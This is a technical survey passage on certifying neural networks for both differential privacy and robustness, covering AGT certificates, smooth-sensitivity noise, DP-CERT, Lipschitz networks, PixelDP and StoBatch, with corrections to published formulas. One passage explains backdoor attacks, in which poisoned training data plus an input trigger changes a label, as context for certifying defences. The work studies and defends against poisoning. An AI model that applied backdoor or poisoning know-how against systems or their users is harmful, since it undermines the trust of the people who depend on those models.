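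The most relevant case for a hospital uses OCTMNIST, a set of 97,477 retinal scans. Sosnin and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to tell normal scans from abnormal ones, leaving out the disease class drusen. They then fine-tuned only the last hidden layer and the output on batches of 6,000 scans, half of them showing drusen. The certified accuracy stayed above that of the original network until about 600 labels per batch could be wrong, or 20% of the drusen scans. If the attacker could alter the images instead, changes larger than r = 0.02 to about 500 scans were enough to erase the benefit of fine-tuning.

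AGT can also help when people ask a company to delete their records. If AGT certifies that retraining without up to k records would not change a predicted label, the company can keep returning that label while k or fewer requests are pending. This guarantee holds only if retraining keeps the other records in their original batches. AGT's bounds are tighter for removal than for any other change it covers, because every gradient that can remain comes from a known record.

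### Changing the input and the training set together

A joint certificate covers changes to the input and to the training set in one proof. AGT produces one by running a range of inputs through the final ranges of weights. If the same label scores highest for every possible output, no combination of an allowed dataset and an allowed input can change the prediction.

For the lender, suppose the input is 90 and r = 20, so the input can lie anywhere between 70 and 110. After two training steps, m lies between 18.75 and 68.75. The score of "high" is the input minus m, so it is at least 70 − 68.75 = 1.25, and the joint certificate holds. After three steps, AGT's upper limit for m is 91.9, so the proof fails, although the true limit is only 61.9.

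With k = 1 and removal, this certificate implies LDCP if the leave-one-out networks keep the other records in their original batches. AGT proves this property without training any of those networks. Larger k gives a stronger property than LDCP, and replacement also covers people who could have been in the dataset but were not.

Sosnin and colleagues introduce the joint calculation to study backdoors. In a backdoor attack, someone poisons the training data so that a small trigger, added to an input later, changes the predicted label. Sosnin and colleagues measure the share of test inputs that the network could mislabel under some combination of allowed trigger and allowed poisoning. To find an upper bound on this share, the calculation has to account for the input and the weights varying at the same time.

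The results on the retinal scans were weak. The attacker could alter training and test images by the same distance r. At r = 0.009, about two brightness steps out of 255, the network's certified accuracy was below 50% even with no poisoned records, and allowing poisoning could only lower it. Attacks might succeed less often than these figures suggest, because the interval bounds may be too loose.

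This experiment also limited how far each training record could change, so its results don't cover removing or replacing a person's record. A joint privacy certificate requires only a different rule in step 3, but Sosnin and colleagues give no results for that combination.

### From stable labels to differential privacy

To get differential privacy from stability certificates, AGT uses them to bound smooth sensitivity. Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith (2011), in *Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis*, define it by taking account of more distant datasets too, with less weight the further away they are:

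S(D) = the maximum, over all datasets D′, of LS(D′) · e^(−β·d(D, D′)).

Here LS is local sensitivity, d is the number of records in which two datasets differ, and β sets how quickly the weight falls. S changes by at most a factor of e^β between neighbouring datasets, so the amount of noise reveals little.

For a classifier with labels 0 and 1, local sensitivity is 1 if replacing one record can change the label and 0 otherwise. Suppose AGT proves the label stable for up to k replacements. A dataset at distance k − 1 has local sensitivity 0, because all its neighbours lie within distance k. A dataset at distance k may have a neighbour at distance k + 1 with the other label. Local sensitivity can therefore first reach 1 at distance k, so S is at most e^(−βk).

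The published formulas differ on this point. *Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training* (Wicker, Sosnin and colleagues, 2024) uses e^(−2β(k+1)). The "+1" counts to the first dataset with a different label, but the count should stop one record earlier, and the original definition has no factor of 2. Sosnin and colleagues later corrected the bound to e^(−βk). With β = 1/6 and k = 20, the earlier formula gives 0.0009 and the corrected one gives 0.036.

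This mistake does less harm than it might, because the usual noise is larger than necessary. Wicker and colleagues add Cauchy noise with scale 6S/ε and set β to ε/6. The extension discussed below uses a tighter rule, with scale S/(ε − β). Moving the centre of Cauchy noise by S adds a privacy loss of at most S divided by the scale, which is ε − β under the tighter rule. Stretching the noise by a factor of e^β adds at most β, so the total privacy loss is at most ε.

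By the same calculation, the usual rule with the correct exponent achieves ε/3, and even the incorrect exponent achieves ε for values up to about 4. For one prediction with ε = 1, the two rules change the label this often:

| Label certified for up to k replacements | Scale 6S/ε, with β = ε/6 | Scale S/(ε − β), with β = ε/2 |
|---|---|---|
| k = 3 | 46% | 23% |
| k = 10 | 37% | 0.9% |
| k = 20 | 13% | 0.006% |
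| k = 50 | 0.09% | practically never |

For example, k = 10 and β = ½ give S = e^(−5) = 0.0067 and a scale of 0.0135. Adding this noise to a label of 0 gives a result above 0.5 about 0.9% of the time, compared with 30% for Laplace noise based on global sensitivity. To get below that 30% rate, the usual rule needs a certificate for k = 13, while the tighter rule needs only k = 3.

### When a sound certificate still gives unsafe noise

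The bound on S must be sound, and the noise must also change gradually between neighbouring datasets. Nissim and colleagues state the second requirement explicitly for approximations.

AGT with plain intervals meets the requirement if it checks every value of k. If two datasets differ in one record, any dataset within k replacements of the first is within k + 1 of the second. At every training step, AGT's ranges for the first dataset with k replacements lie inside its ranges for the second with k + 1, because wider weight ranges give wider gradient ranges and the extra allowance of κ covers the record that differs. So if AGT certifies k + 1 replacements for one dataset, it certifies at least k for the other.

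Skipping values of k breaks this guarantee. Wicker and colleagues recommend running AGT for about ten values, since more add little accuracy. But if a service checks only k = 10 and k = 20, one dataset might pass at 20 while its neighbour passes only up to 19. The service would then use k = 10 for the neighbour. With the tighter rule at ε = 1, the wrong label would be 148 times as likely for the neighbour, while differential privacy allows a factor of only 2.7.

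A developer should therefore run AGT for every k from 1 up to some maximum, which is practical for small networks. Wicker and colleagues trained a film-review classifier with AGT in 55 seconds, compared with 25 seconds for ordinary training. At that rate, checking every k up to 50 would take about 46 minutes.

Methods other than plain intervals need a separate argument. A solver that runs out of time may return a tight range for one dataset and a loose one for its neighbour. CROWN can do the same in deeper networks, because it chooses its bounding lines based on the ranges it receives.

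### Private answers in practice

Wicker and colleagues applied AGT to a film-review classifier in which most of the network came from public data. They used GPT-2, an older language model from OpenAI, to turn each of 40,000 reviews into 768 numbers, then trained a network with 100 hidden neurons to tell positive reviews from negative ones. It reached almost 80% accuracy, with certificates for k up to 50. Fewer predictions stayed certified as training continued, so stopping early gave stronger privacy.

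On the retinal scans, they could certify well over 90% of test inputs for small k. Accuracy on the drusen scans ranged from about 60% to 86%, depending mostly on the clipping limit. A lower limit made more predictions stable but the network less accurate. With noise based on their certificates, predictions stayed accurate at values of ε up to ten times smaller than with global sensitivity.

Wicker and colleagues also suggest keeping the noise fixed and reporting a smaller ε for stable predictions. With noise set for ε = 1, k = 50 and δ = 10⁻⁵, their formula gives about 0.4. This figure applies only to the dataset at hand, much like iDP. The same noise would allow a privacy loss of ε = 1 on a dataset where one record can change the label, so the service cannot advertise 0.4 as its differential privacy guarantee.

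Under basic composition, a thousand answers at ε = 0.1 still use up a privacy budget of ε = 100, even if each one is almost always correct.

### Predicting numbers instead of labels

In September 2026, Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Based Differentially Private Learning*, extended AGT to regression and to the release of private weights. Their regression method, AGT-R, starts from the lowest and highest prediction that k changed records could cause, l_k and u_k. The local sensitivity of any dataset at distance k is then at most

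max(u_(k+1) − l_k, u_k − l_(k+1)).

Multiplying this by e^(−βk) and taking the maximum over k gives the smooth bound. The maximum should include k = 0, the dataset itself, which the paper's formula leaves out. This omission can make the noise too small by a factor of up to e^β.

Ghitu and Wicker's pseudocode measures how far the changed predictions can move from the original one, which is the wrong comparison because two neighbouring datasets could move the prediction in opposite directions. The experiments appear to use the correct comparison, so anyone implementing AGT-R should follow the formula above. Ghitu and Wicker also state that any sound ranges make the bound smooth, which is too general for the reasons given above. For values of k they did not test, they use the result for the next larger tested value, which keeps the bound sound but not smooth.

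AGT-R can produce finite noise even when predictions have no natural limit, because clipping limits how far training can move the weights. Ghitu and Wicker tested it on 40,000 points scattered around a straight line and on California Housing, which contains 20,640 records for predicting house values. On California Housing, they used a network with 64 hidden neurons, and at ε = 1 AGT-R's error was 4.5 times lower than the error with noise based on global sensitivity. It was over 30 times lower when they allowed δ = 10⁻⁵. This advantage depends partly on the prediction range they chose, ten standard deviations, because that range determines the global sensitivity.

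PATE trains separate networks on parts of the dataset and adds noise to their combined answer. On California Housing, it was more accurate than AGT-R alone, and it was the best method overall when δ = 0. When δ = 10⁻⁵, the best method applied AGT-R to each of PATE's networks. From ε = 2 upwards, this combination's squared error was within 0.06 of the 0.94 achieved without privacy.

Larger batches lowered the smooth sensitivity bound, from about 6 with batches of 250 to 0.4 with batches of 4,000 and 0.08 when every step used all 16,512 training records. On the straight-line data, replacing intervals with an exact program over 16 steps reduced the bound from 0.25 to 0.015 and made the predictions four to six times as accurate.

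### Releasing private weights

Abstract Gradient Sampling (AGS) adds noise to the trained weights, so anyone can use the released model as often as they like without further privacy loss. AGS can train normally, apart from clipping, and add noise only once at the end, whereas DP-SGD adds noise at every step.

The noise grows with the size of the model because it depends on the sum of the sensitivities of all the weights. More weights also require a smaller β, because each coordinate's noise reveals a little about the noise's scale. In the experiments with δ = 0, β was ε/2p for a model with p weights. With 45 weights and ε = 1, e^(−βk) halves every 62 records. With 12,000 weights, it would halve about every 16,600 records, and AGT's ranges would have to stay narrow for thousands of changed records to be useful.

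Ghitu and Wicker therefore tested very small models. For the two real datasets, they compressed either a fixed encoder's output or the raw pixels to eight numbers, and trained only the final linear classifier. The guarantee covers this classifier, so a compression step fitted to private records would need a separate guarantee.

| Dataset | Private records | Weights released | ε needed to match non-private accuracy, with δ = 0 |
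|---|---|---|---|
| Two artificial clusters | 200 | 9 | Not matched at 30 (86%, against 90%) |
| MNIST, digits 0 to 4 | 28,596 | 45 | 15 |
| IMDB film reviews | 20,000 | 18 | 5 |

AGS was more accurate than PATE on both real datasets for ε ≥ 2, except on MNIST with δ = 0. On the film reviews with δ = 10⁻⁵, it led by over 10 percentage points for ε between 1.5 and 7.

AGS also did better than DP-SGD when both used the same training settings and basic composition, although on MNIST with δ = 0 this was true only for ε of 5 or more. This comparison favours AGS because basic composition split DP-SGD's privacy budget evenly across 1,000 training steps, while AGS used its whole budget on a single release. When Ghitu and Wicker tuned DP-SGD and used better privacy accounting, it beat AGS in every setup and came close to non-private accuracy at ε = 1.

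AGS can also release noisy weights several times during training. After each release, the ranges shrink to a single point, because the noisy weights are already private and training can continue from them. This stops the ranges from widening indefinitely, but each release uses part of the privacy budget. On 30,222 census records with a total ε of 10, accuracy fell from about 82% to below 78% once there were four releases. With ε = 50, it fell that far at 16 releases.

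Training with the bounds takes about ten times as much computation, because each value of k needs its own run. Ghitu and Wicker recommend AGS for compact models or for the small trainable part of a larger one. They tested the second option on SST-2, a set of sentences labelled as positive or negative. They fine-tuned a language encoder with DP-SGD, then trained its classifier with AGS. This combination came within 4 percentage points of the non-private accuracy of 94.3%. DP-SGD alone did better in most settings, but the combination did better when there were only 10,000 training sentences.

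## Training with differential privacy, then certifying robustness

The simplest way to get a network that is both private and robust is to train it with DP-SGD and then run an unmodified robustness verifier on it.

Training with differential privacy and then certifying robustness produces two separate guarantees. The ε and δ cover the training procedure, while the robustness certificate covers only the network from that run. A hospital that retrains on the same records needs new robustness proofs and uses more of its privacy budget. Discarded networks also count toward the budget. If a developer trains ten networks at ε = 1 and releases the most robust one, basic composition guarantees only ε = 10, because the choice depends on all ten.

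The two guarantees together are still weaker than a joint certificate, because the robustness proof does not cover the networks that training on other datasets would have produced. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) addresses this by treating DP-SGD and Gaussian noise at prediction time as one randomized procedure and certifying it against simultaneous changes to the training data and the input.

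### When verification costs privacy

Verifying a differentially private network on public inputs is post-processing, so it does not weaken the privacy guarantee. A hospital can verify a network it trained with differential privacy on any number of public scans and publish every certified radius and counterexample.

Verifying a network on private records can leak information about them, even if the network was trained privately. Suppose private training gives the lender an income threshold of m = 48, which it publishes. The lender then verifies the network on its own training records and reports that the smallest certified radius is 18. The label changes only when an income crosses 48, so the radius is the distance from 48, and someone in the dataset must earn either 30 or 66. The lender computed this radius from the raw data without adding noise, so releasing it doesn't satisfy differential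 privacy for any finite ε.

Publishing only the number of records that passed is not safe either, because an attacker who knows every record except one can work out whether that one passed. Adding or removing one record changes the count by at most 1, so Laplace noise with scale 1/ε is enough to protect each record. With 1,000 records and ε = 0.1, the noise changes the count by 10 on average, or the pass rate by one percentage point.

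If these records were also used for training, the two ε values add up. If the records belong to other patients, each patient's privacy loss comes only from the dataset that contains their record. Developers can also leak private data by using it to choose settings, for example by picking the learning rate that gives the highest certified accuracy on private scans.

### DP-CERT

In *Augment then Smooth*, Wu, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues (2023) tried this pipeline with randomized smoothing and found that DP-SGD alone gave poor certificates. A network trained only on clean images often mislabels the noisy copies that smoothing relies on. Their method, DP-CERT, therefore includes noisy copies in training.

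The copies could easily weaken the privacy guarantee. If a record and two noisy copies entered the batch as separate examples, one person could contribute three clipped gradients, with a total length of up to 3C. The noise would have to be three times as large for the same ε. DP-CERT instead averages the gradients of all versions of a record and then clips the average:

clip_C( (g₀ + g₁ + … + g_K) / (K + 1) ),

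where g₀ comes from the original record and the others from its K copies. The result has length at most C however many copies there are, so ε is the same as in ordinary DP-SGD. The extra cost is in computation, which grows with K.

The copies can also be adversarial examples. At each step, the algorithm can search for a small change to a record that raises the loss and include the altered version in that record's average. The search uses only the record itself and the current weights, which are already private. If it also used other people's records, one person could influence many clipped gradients and the privacy proof would fail.

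By the same reasoning, a developer could train on each record's worst-case loss under interval bounds, as Gowal and colleagues did. This should produce networks better suited to deterministic verifiers, but Wu and colleagues did not test it.

The DP-CERT paper compares four versions of the method. DP-Gaussian uses only noisy copies of each record, while DP-SmoothAdv uses adversarial examples. DP-Stability penalises differences between the network's outputs for a record and its noisy copies, and DP-MACER adds a term to the loss that favours larger certified radii.

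Wu and colleagues ran tests on three image datasets with ten classes each: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles). For the first two, they trained a four-layer convolutional network from scratch. For CIFAR-10, they fine-tuned a small vision transformer pretrained on public images. They trained all the private networks with ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁵, and computed the robustness certificates using 10,000 noisy copies per image and a confidence of 99.9%.

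The table gives each network's ordinary accuracy, followed by its certified accuracy, which is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.25. The smoothing noise has a standard deviation of 0.25.

| Training | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, not private | 99.1%, 83.6% | 89.3%, 55.5% | 94.8%, 9.5% |
| DP-SGD | 98.1%, 88.3% | 85.9%, 53.2% | 89.7%, 3.3% |
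| DP-Gaussian | 98.1%, 95.7% | 84.8%, 75.8% | 87.6%, 41.8% |
| DP-SmoothAdv | 98.1%, 96.0% | 84.0%, 75.9% | 87.9%, 44.3% |

These radii use straight-line (L2) distance, not the L∞ distance of the earlier examples. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing all of them by one brightness step moves the image by √3072/255, or about 0.22. A radius of 0.25 therefore covers changing every value by just over one step.

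Training on noisy copies raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 3.3% to 41.8% and lowered ordinary accuracy by about two points. With more smoothing noise, at a standard deviation of 1, DP-Gaussian certified 85.6% of MNIST images, while DP-SGD alone certified 10.4%. A classifier that gave every image the same label would achieve about the same result as DP-SGD alone.

Privacy is not the main reason DP-SGD did so badly. The ordinary network also trained without noisy copies, and it did worse than DP-SGD on MNIST. The comparison included no non-private network trained on noisy copies, so the results do not show how much certified accuracy is lost to privacy.

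The more elaborate versions of DP-CERT were barely better than DP-Gaussian, and one or two copies per record were enough. Wu and colleagues recommend DP-Gaussian for training from scratch. For fine-tuning, they prefer DP-Stability, which had the highest ordinary accuracy of the four versions on CIFAR-10.

They also report a large improvement over TransDenoiser, the strongest earlier method with both guarantees, but give inconsistent figures for it. The abstract puts certified accuracy at up to 2.5 times TransDenoiser's, while the main text puts it at over 250% better at a radius of 0.7, which would be more than 3.5 times as high. They copied TransDenoiser's results from its own paper, and the two methods started from different pretrained networks, so some of the improvement may not come from DP-CERT.

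In 2026, Jin and colleagues still cited DP-CERT as their example of combining private training with robustness certification. Most of the recent work discussed below is about why the two goals conflict, not about improving these certificates.

### Are private networks easier to fool?

Early evidence suggested that networks trained with differential privacy are less robust. In *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020) trained the same MNIST classifier with and without DP-SGD. On clean images, the private network was 96.5% accurate and the ordinary one 99.1%. Under an attack with r = 0.1, accuracy fell to 60.9% for the private network and 80.4% for the ordinary one. The private network was also less robust to non-adversarial changes. On artificially brightened images, it was 27.6% accurate, compared with 96.7% for the ordinary network.

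Tursynbek and colleagues also found some settings in which private networks seemed more robust. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, showed that this was probably an illusion. In some private networks, most gradients were zero and the rest were enormous, so attacks that follow the gradient got stuck. An attack that used only the predicted labels fooled one such network on 95% of images, compared with 19% for an ordinary network. (*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) cites these two figures as membership inference results, which is a mistake.)

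Evidence that a private network is robust is much weaker when it comes only from gradient-based attacks than when it comes from a sound verifier.

The results of Boenisch and colleagues also depended heavily on the clipping limit C, which has no effect on ε. With the noise multiplier σ fixed at 1.3, the label-only attack fooled the model on 22% of images when C was 1 and 87% when it was 10. DP-SGD adds noise with standard deviation σC, so at the same learning rate, raising C from 1 to 10 makes the noise move the weights ten times as far at each step. The largest possible contribution from one record grows by the same factor, so the extra noise does not improve privacy.

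Bu and Zhang (2022), in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, argue that earlier researchers blamed privacy for the effects of poorly chosen settings. They took a network pretrained on public images and trained only its last layer on CIFAR-10, with ε = 2. A learning rate of 1/32 gave 90.8% ordinary accuracy and 81.0% accuracy under attack at r = 2/255. A learning rate of 1/2 raised ordinary accuracy to 92.7% but cut accuracy under attack to 27.0%. A developer who tunes only for ordinary accuracy would therefore choose the much less robust network.

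When neither network had trained on adversarial examples in these tests, the private network, with settings chosen for robustness, scored 68.9% at r = 4/255, against 53.6% for its non-private counterpart. When both had, the non-private network did better, scoring 83.1% against 75.6%.

The good results may also depend on training only the last layer. Bu and Zhang trained whole networks on photographs of faces, without searching for the most robust settings. At r = 2/255, all but one of those networks had an accuracy of about 2% or less, whether or not they were private.

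All these figures come from attacks, so the true robustness could be lower. On CIFAR-10, DP-CERT's best certified accuracy was 44%. This was for changes to every pixel about half as large as those in the attack under which Bu and Zhang's network kept 81% accuracy.

### How noise and clipping affect robustness

Noise in the weights can harm robustness more than accuracy. Suppose private training leaves random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 on 784 weights that would otherwise be zero, one for each pixel of an image. If every pixel is mid-grey (0.5), the noise typically shifts the score by only about 0.14, because the positive and negative weights mostly cancel out. But an attacker who can change each pixel by r = 0.1 can shift the score by about 0.63, by brightening the pixels with positive weights and darkening the others. The noise also loosens interval bounds, because they add up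 the sizes of the weights regardless of sign.

Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, analyse this effect in a small convolutional network. They derive an upper bound on the loss under attack, which includes a term proportional to

r · σₙ · √T,

where σₙ is the standard deviation of the noise at each step and T is the number of steps. Longer training therefore gives the noise more time to build up. Because this is only an upper bound, it does not prove that private networks must be less robust. In their tests on artificial data, more noise did raise the loss under attack, though only for some groups of examples.

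Their experiments on real images are less informative about privacy. At ε = 3, a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 58% to 3% under attack at r = 4/255. However, the results include no ordinary network for comparison, and ordinary networks often lose most of their accuracy under such attacks too.

Clipping has more mixed effects. Unusual or difficult examples tend to have large gradients, so clipping limits how much the network learns from them. Wu and colleagues measured how strongly the loss on each MNIST test image responds to small changes in the image. After DP-SGD, a distinct group of images had very strong responses, which makes them easier to attack. DP-Gaussian generally weakened the responses.

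They also estimated a local Lipschitz constant for each image, which is the largest change in the network's internal representation per unit of change in the input, measured near that image. Images with larger constants tended to have smaller certified radii, and the constants tracked the radii of private networks more closely than the gradients did. A developer could use them to look for weak spots before running the network on thousands of noisy copies of each image, but they are estimates and can't prove that the network is robust.

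Clipping can also improve robustness. Bu and Zhang studied a linear classifier for two classes, one more spread out than the other. In ordinary training, the more spread-out class produces larger gradients, which move the boundary towards the position with the best ordinary accuracy. With a small clipping limit, every example has equal influence on the boundary, which can then settle in a more robust position, even without noise.

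Adversarial training makes private learning harder still. Hayes, Balle and Kumar (2022), in *Learning to be adversarially robust and differentially private*, derived bounds on how fast a linear classifier learns. Privacy adds a term that grows with the noise and with the number of input features, so they expect larger images to be harder. They also trained four versions of an MNIST network, with ε = 3.8 for the private ones:

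| Training | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.0% |
| Adversarial | 99.2% |
| Private | 96.1% |
| Private and adversarial | 94.4% |

Adversarial training did not reduce accuracy in networks trained without differential privacy, but it lowered the accuracy of private networks by 1.7 points. It also improved robustness somewhat less in the private networks, and this difference was larger on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

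### Does robust training leak more about its records?

Without differential privacy, robust training often makes a network leak more about its training data. Hayes and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Song, Shokri and Mittal, who tested six defences against adversarial examples and found that all six made membership inference more successful. Robust training teaches the network to keep its answer constant around every training record. If the network learns this better for its training records than for new ones, an attacker can use the difference in stability to infer which records it was trained on.

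Tursynbek and colleagues describe a proof by Hayes that adversarial training can make membership inference easier or harder, depending on the size of the perturbations and the number of training records.

When adversarial training takes place inside DP-SGD, ε limits how much the model leaks about each training record. At ε = 3, an attacker with a 1% false-alarm rate can identify at most about 20% of members (plus δ). Robust training may bring the actual leakage closer to this limit but cannot push it past the limit, provided that each record's adversarial examples contribute only to that record's clipped gradient.

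Defences without differential privacy have no such limit, and recent work suggests that some of them protect privacy but reduce robustness. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) studied defences against model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs images that resemble the training data. The networks that leaked less tended to be easier to fool with adversarial examples. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) used attacks adapted to each defence and found the same tradeoff in newer defences that had seemed to avoid it. A stronger attack on such a defence is therefore likely to reveal more than the original tests did.

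### One limit for both guarantees

DP-CERT trains the network to tolerate noise and then measures its robustness. *DP-SGD Without Clipping* (Béthune, Masséna and colleagues, 2023) instead restricts the network itself, so that the same restriction helps to prove both privacy and robustness.

They use Lipschitz networks, in which no layer can increase the distance between two inputs by more than a fixed factor. If this factor is 1 for every layer, moving the input by a distance d moves the vector of scores by at most d. The difference between any two scores then changes by at most √2 · d, so a prediction with margin m is robust for every r below

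m / √2.

A margin of 0.5 gives a radius of 0.35, again in L2 distance. Computing it requires one run of the network and no solver.

The same limit controls how much one record can affect training. The gradient for a layer's weights can be no longer than the product of three quantities: how fast the loss changes with the scores, how much the later layers can stretch a change, and the length of the layer's input. Suppose the loss changes by at most L per unit of change in the scores, inputs have length at most X, and the layers have no biases. Each layer's gradient then has length at most L · X, and the gradient for a network of D layers has length at most

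L · X · √D.

With L = 1, X = 1 and four layers, the limit is 2. In a batch of 1,000 records, adding or removing one changes the average gradient by at most 0.002. This bound is known without looking at the data, so the algorithm can skip clipping. It computes an ordinary average gradient, adds noise scaled to the known limit and updates the weights. If any layer exceeds its stretching limit after the update, the algorithm scales it back. This scaling is post-processing, so it adds no privacy loss.

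Each layer's stretching factor has to stay close to 1. At 1.1, 20 layers could magnify a change 6.7 times, and the noise would have to grow accordingly. At 0.9, they would shrink the change to 12% of its size, and the network would barely learn. Béthune and colleagues therefore favour layers that preserve lengths almost exactly, although these are hard to build for convolutions.

The method saves time and memory, especially with large batches, because it doesn't compute a separate gradient for each record. Its main drawback is that the noise depends on the largest possible gradient, even late in training, when gradients are usually much smaller. On nine tabular datasets, the method scored within about one point of DP-SGD on seven, 7.8 points lower on another, and 8.3 points higher on the last. The scores use a standard 100-point measure of how well a classifier ranks positive cases above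 negative ones.

Béthune and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with both guarantees, and they conclude that privacy and robustness do not necessarily conflict. They believe they were the first to combine Lipschitz robustness certificates with private training.

An auditor would need to check several details before accepting both certificates. Béthune and colleagues calculate ε as though they had sampled each batch independently, but they shuffle the data, the same mismatch described earlier for DP-SGD. They also leave out the privacy loss from searching for good settings.

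Béthune and colleagues use power iteration to estimate how much each layer can stretch distances. This method is fast but approaches the true value from below, so if it stops early, a layer may stretch distances slightly more than the certificate assumes. The claimed radius would then be too large and the privacy noise too small, and this one numerical error could invalidate both guarantees. Computing a guaranteed upper bound on each layer's stretching and using it in both calculations would fix this.

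## Turning a robustness guarantee into a privacy guarantee, and the reverse

The records in the definition of differential privacy can be the pixels of one image instead of people, so that the "dataset" is the input a network is about to classify. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, used this reading to build PixelDP, a robustness method that uses the mathematics of differential privacy.

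PixelDP adds noise to the input or to an early layer, which makes the network's scores random. Two inputs count as neighbours if they lie within distance r of each other, and the noise is large enough to make the scores (ε, δ)-differentially private for all such neighbours. The layers after the noise preserve this property because they only post-process the noisy values, so the method doesn't have to analyse them and works on networks far too large for a MILP solver.

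### PixelDP's condition for an unchanged label

PixelDP predicts the label with the highest average score over the noise. Every score lies between 0 and 1, so its average is the area under its tail probabilities:

average score = ∫₀¹ Pr[score > t] dt.

Differential privacy limits how much each of these probabilities can differ between neighbours. Write s_A(x) for label A's average score at x. Integrating the limit gives, for any neighbour x′,

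s_A(x) ≤ e^ε · s_A(x′) + δ.

Ignoring δ, an attacker who moves the input by up to r can lower A's average to no less than e^(−ε) · s_A, and can raise B's to no more than e^ε · s_B. The label therefore stays the same if

s_A > e^(2ε) · s_B.

With δ included, the right-hand side grows by (1 + e^ε)δ.

Suppose A averages 0.6, B averages 0.4 and ε = 0.2. The attacker can push A down to 0.491 and B up to 0.489, so A still wins. A stays ahead as long as ε is below ½ · ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.203. With the noise fixed, ε grows in proportion to r, so the certified distance is only about 1% larger than the r that gives ε = 0.2.

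PixelDP estimates the averages by running the network many times, so its certificates hold with a stated confidence. Lecuyer and colleagues found that about 300 runs were usually enough, which made a prediction 42 times slower. On ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, noise designed for r = 0.1 lowered ordinary accuracy from 77.5% to 68.3%. The network was correct and certified on 59% of test images for L2 changes of up to 0.09. The bounds for L∞ changes were too loose to be practical.

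PixelDP uses the definition of differential privacy, but its final prediction does not hide the input as that definition suggests. One noisy run at ε = 0.2 reveals little about which of two neighbouring images the network received. But PixelDP averages 300 runs, and under basic composition their total is ε = 60. Lecuyer and colleagues state that the averaged prediction is not differentially private and does not need to be.

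### The Gaussian smoothing radius

Randomized smoothing, described earlier, keeps PixelDP's idea and replaces its general-purpose bound with one made for Gaussian noise. Jin and colleagues quote the result from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the most common label gets a share of at least p_A, and every other label gets at most p_B, then the smoothed label cannot change within an L2 distance of

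r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p.

For shares of 0.6 and 0.4, Φ⁻¹ gives 0.253 and −0.253, so the radius is 0.063 when σ = 0.25. With the same noise and shares and the most favourable δ, PixelDP's Gaussian version certifies a radius of only about 0.015. The later formula certifies a radius about four times as large for the same classifier because it uses the exact shape of the noise instead of summarising it by one pair of ε and δ. At this noise level, the top label needs a share of at least 84% to reach the radius of 0.25 used in the DP-CERT results.

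### Why this noise does not protect the training set

Both methods compare neighbouring inputs using the same weights, and no other dataset appears in the proof.

We can check this on the lender's network. Suppose the service adds Gaussian noise with σ = 20 to an income of 28 and returns the more common label. With all three people in the training set, the threshold is 50, so 86% of the noisy copies get "low". The formula gives a radius of 20 · 1.1 = 22, which is exactly the distance to the threshold. Without the person who earns 100, the threshold is 25 and "high" wins with 56%. Both labels are the same as they were without noise, so an attacker who knows the other two incomes still learns that the third person took part.

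### StoBatch and its privacy budget

Some schemes try to get both guarantees from one set of noise. The most developed is StoBatch, introduced in *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (Phan, Thai and colleagues, 2019). It adds Laplace noise to the training inputs, to the outputs of the first layer, and to the part of the loss that uses the true labels. It also trains on adversarial examples, which it makes from the noisy inputs so that they reveal nothing further about the originals. When the trained network classifies an input, StoBatch adds fresh noise of the same size to the input and to the first layer's outputs, which supports a PixelDP-style certificate.

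With both noise sources, that certificate covers only smaller attacks than either source would certify alone, because their ε values add. If one source alone would certify attacks up to size a and the other up to size b, the combined formula certifies attacks up to size ab/(a + b). For example, two sources that would each certify attacks up to size 2 certify attacks only up to size 1 together.

Phan and colleagues state the total privacy budget as

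ε = ε₁ + ε₁/γₓ + ε₁/γ + ε₂.

The first term is the privacy budget for training the first layer, the second for the noisy inputs, the third for the noisy first-layer outputs and the fourth for the labels. Unlike the ε of DP-SGD, this total does not grow with the number of training steps. The argument is that StoBatch adds noise to the data once, splits the data into fixed batches that do not overlap, and never uses the original data again, so all later training is post-processing.

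That reasoning works for the inputs, but the labels are harder. StoBatch multiplies them by the last hidden layer's outputs and adds noise to the products. Those outputs change whenever the weights do, so each pass through the data computes something new from the true labels. If the noise stays the same, as in the published algorithm, someone who saw two updates from the same batch could subtract one from the other and cancel the noise. If the noise is fresh each time, each pass adds ε₂ to the total privacy loss under basic composition, and one of the CIFAR-10 settings requires 600 passes.

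The privacy loss that StoBatch assigns to the noisy inputs, ε₁/γₓ, also looks far too small. The Laplace noise on each feature has scale γₓ/ε₁, where γₓ = d(β + 2)/m for d features, β neurons in the first layer and batches of m records. The Laplace mechanism's ε is the largest possible total change in a record's features divided by the noise scale, so ε₁/γₓ is right only if that change is at most 1. StoBatch scales features to between −1 and 1, so replacing a record can change them by as much as 2d in total. For images with 784 pixels, 98 neurons, batches of 1,000 and ε₁ = 1, the stated privacy loss is 0.013 and the correct one is 20.

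A third problem is that the pseudocode adds the same noise vector to every record, though this may be only a slip. Subtracting one noisy record from another would then give the exact difference between the originals. Implementations of StoBatch should draw separate noise for each record.

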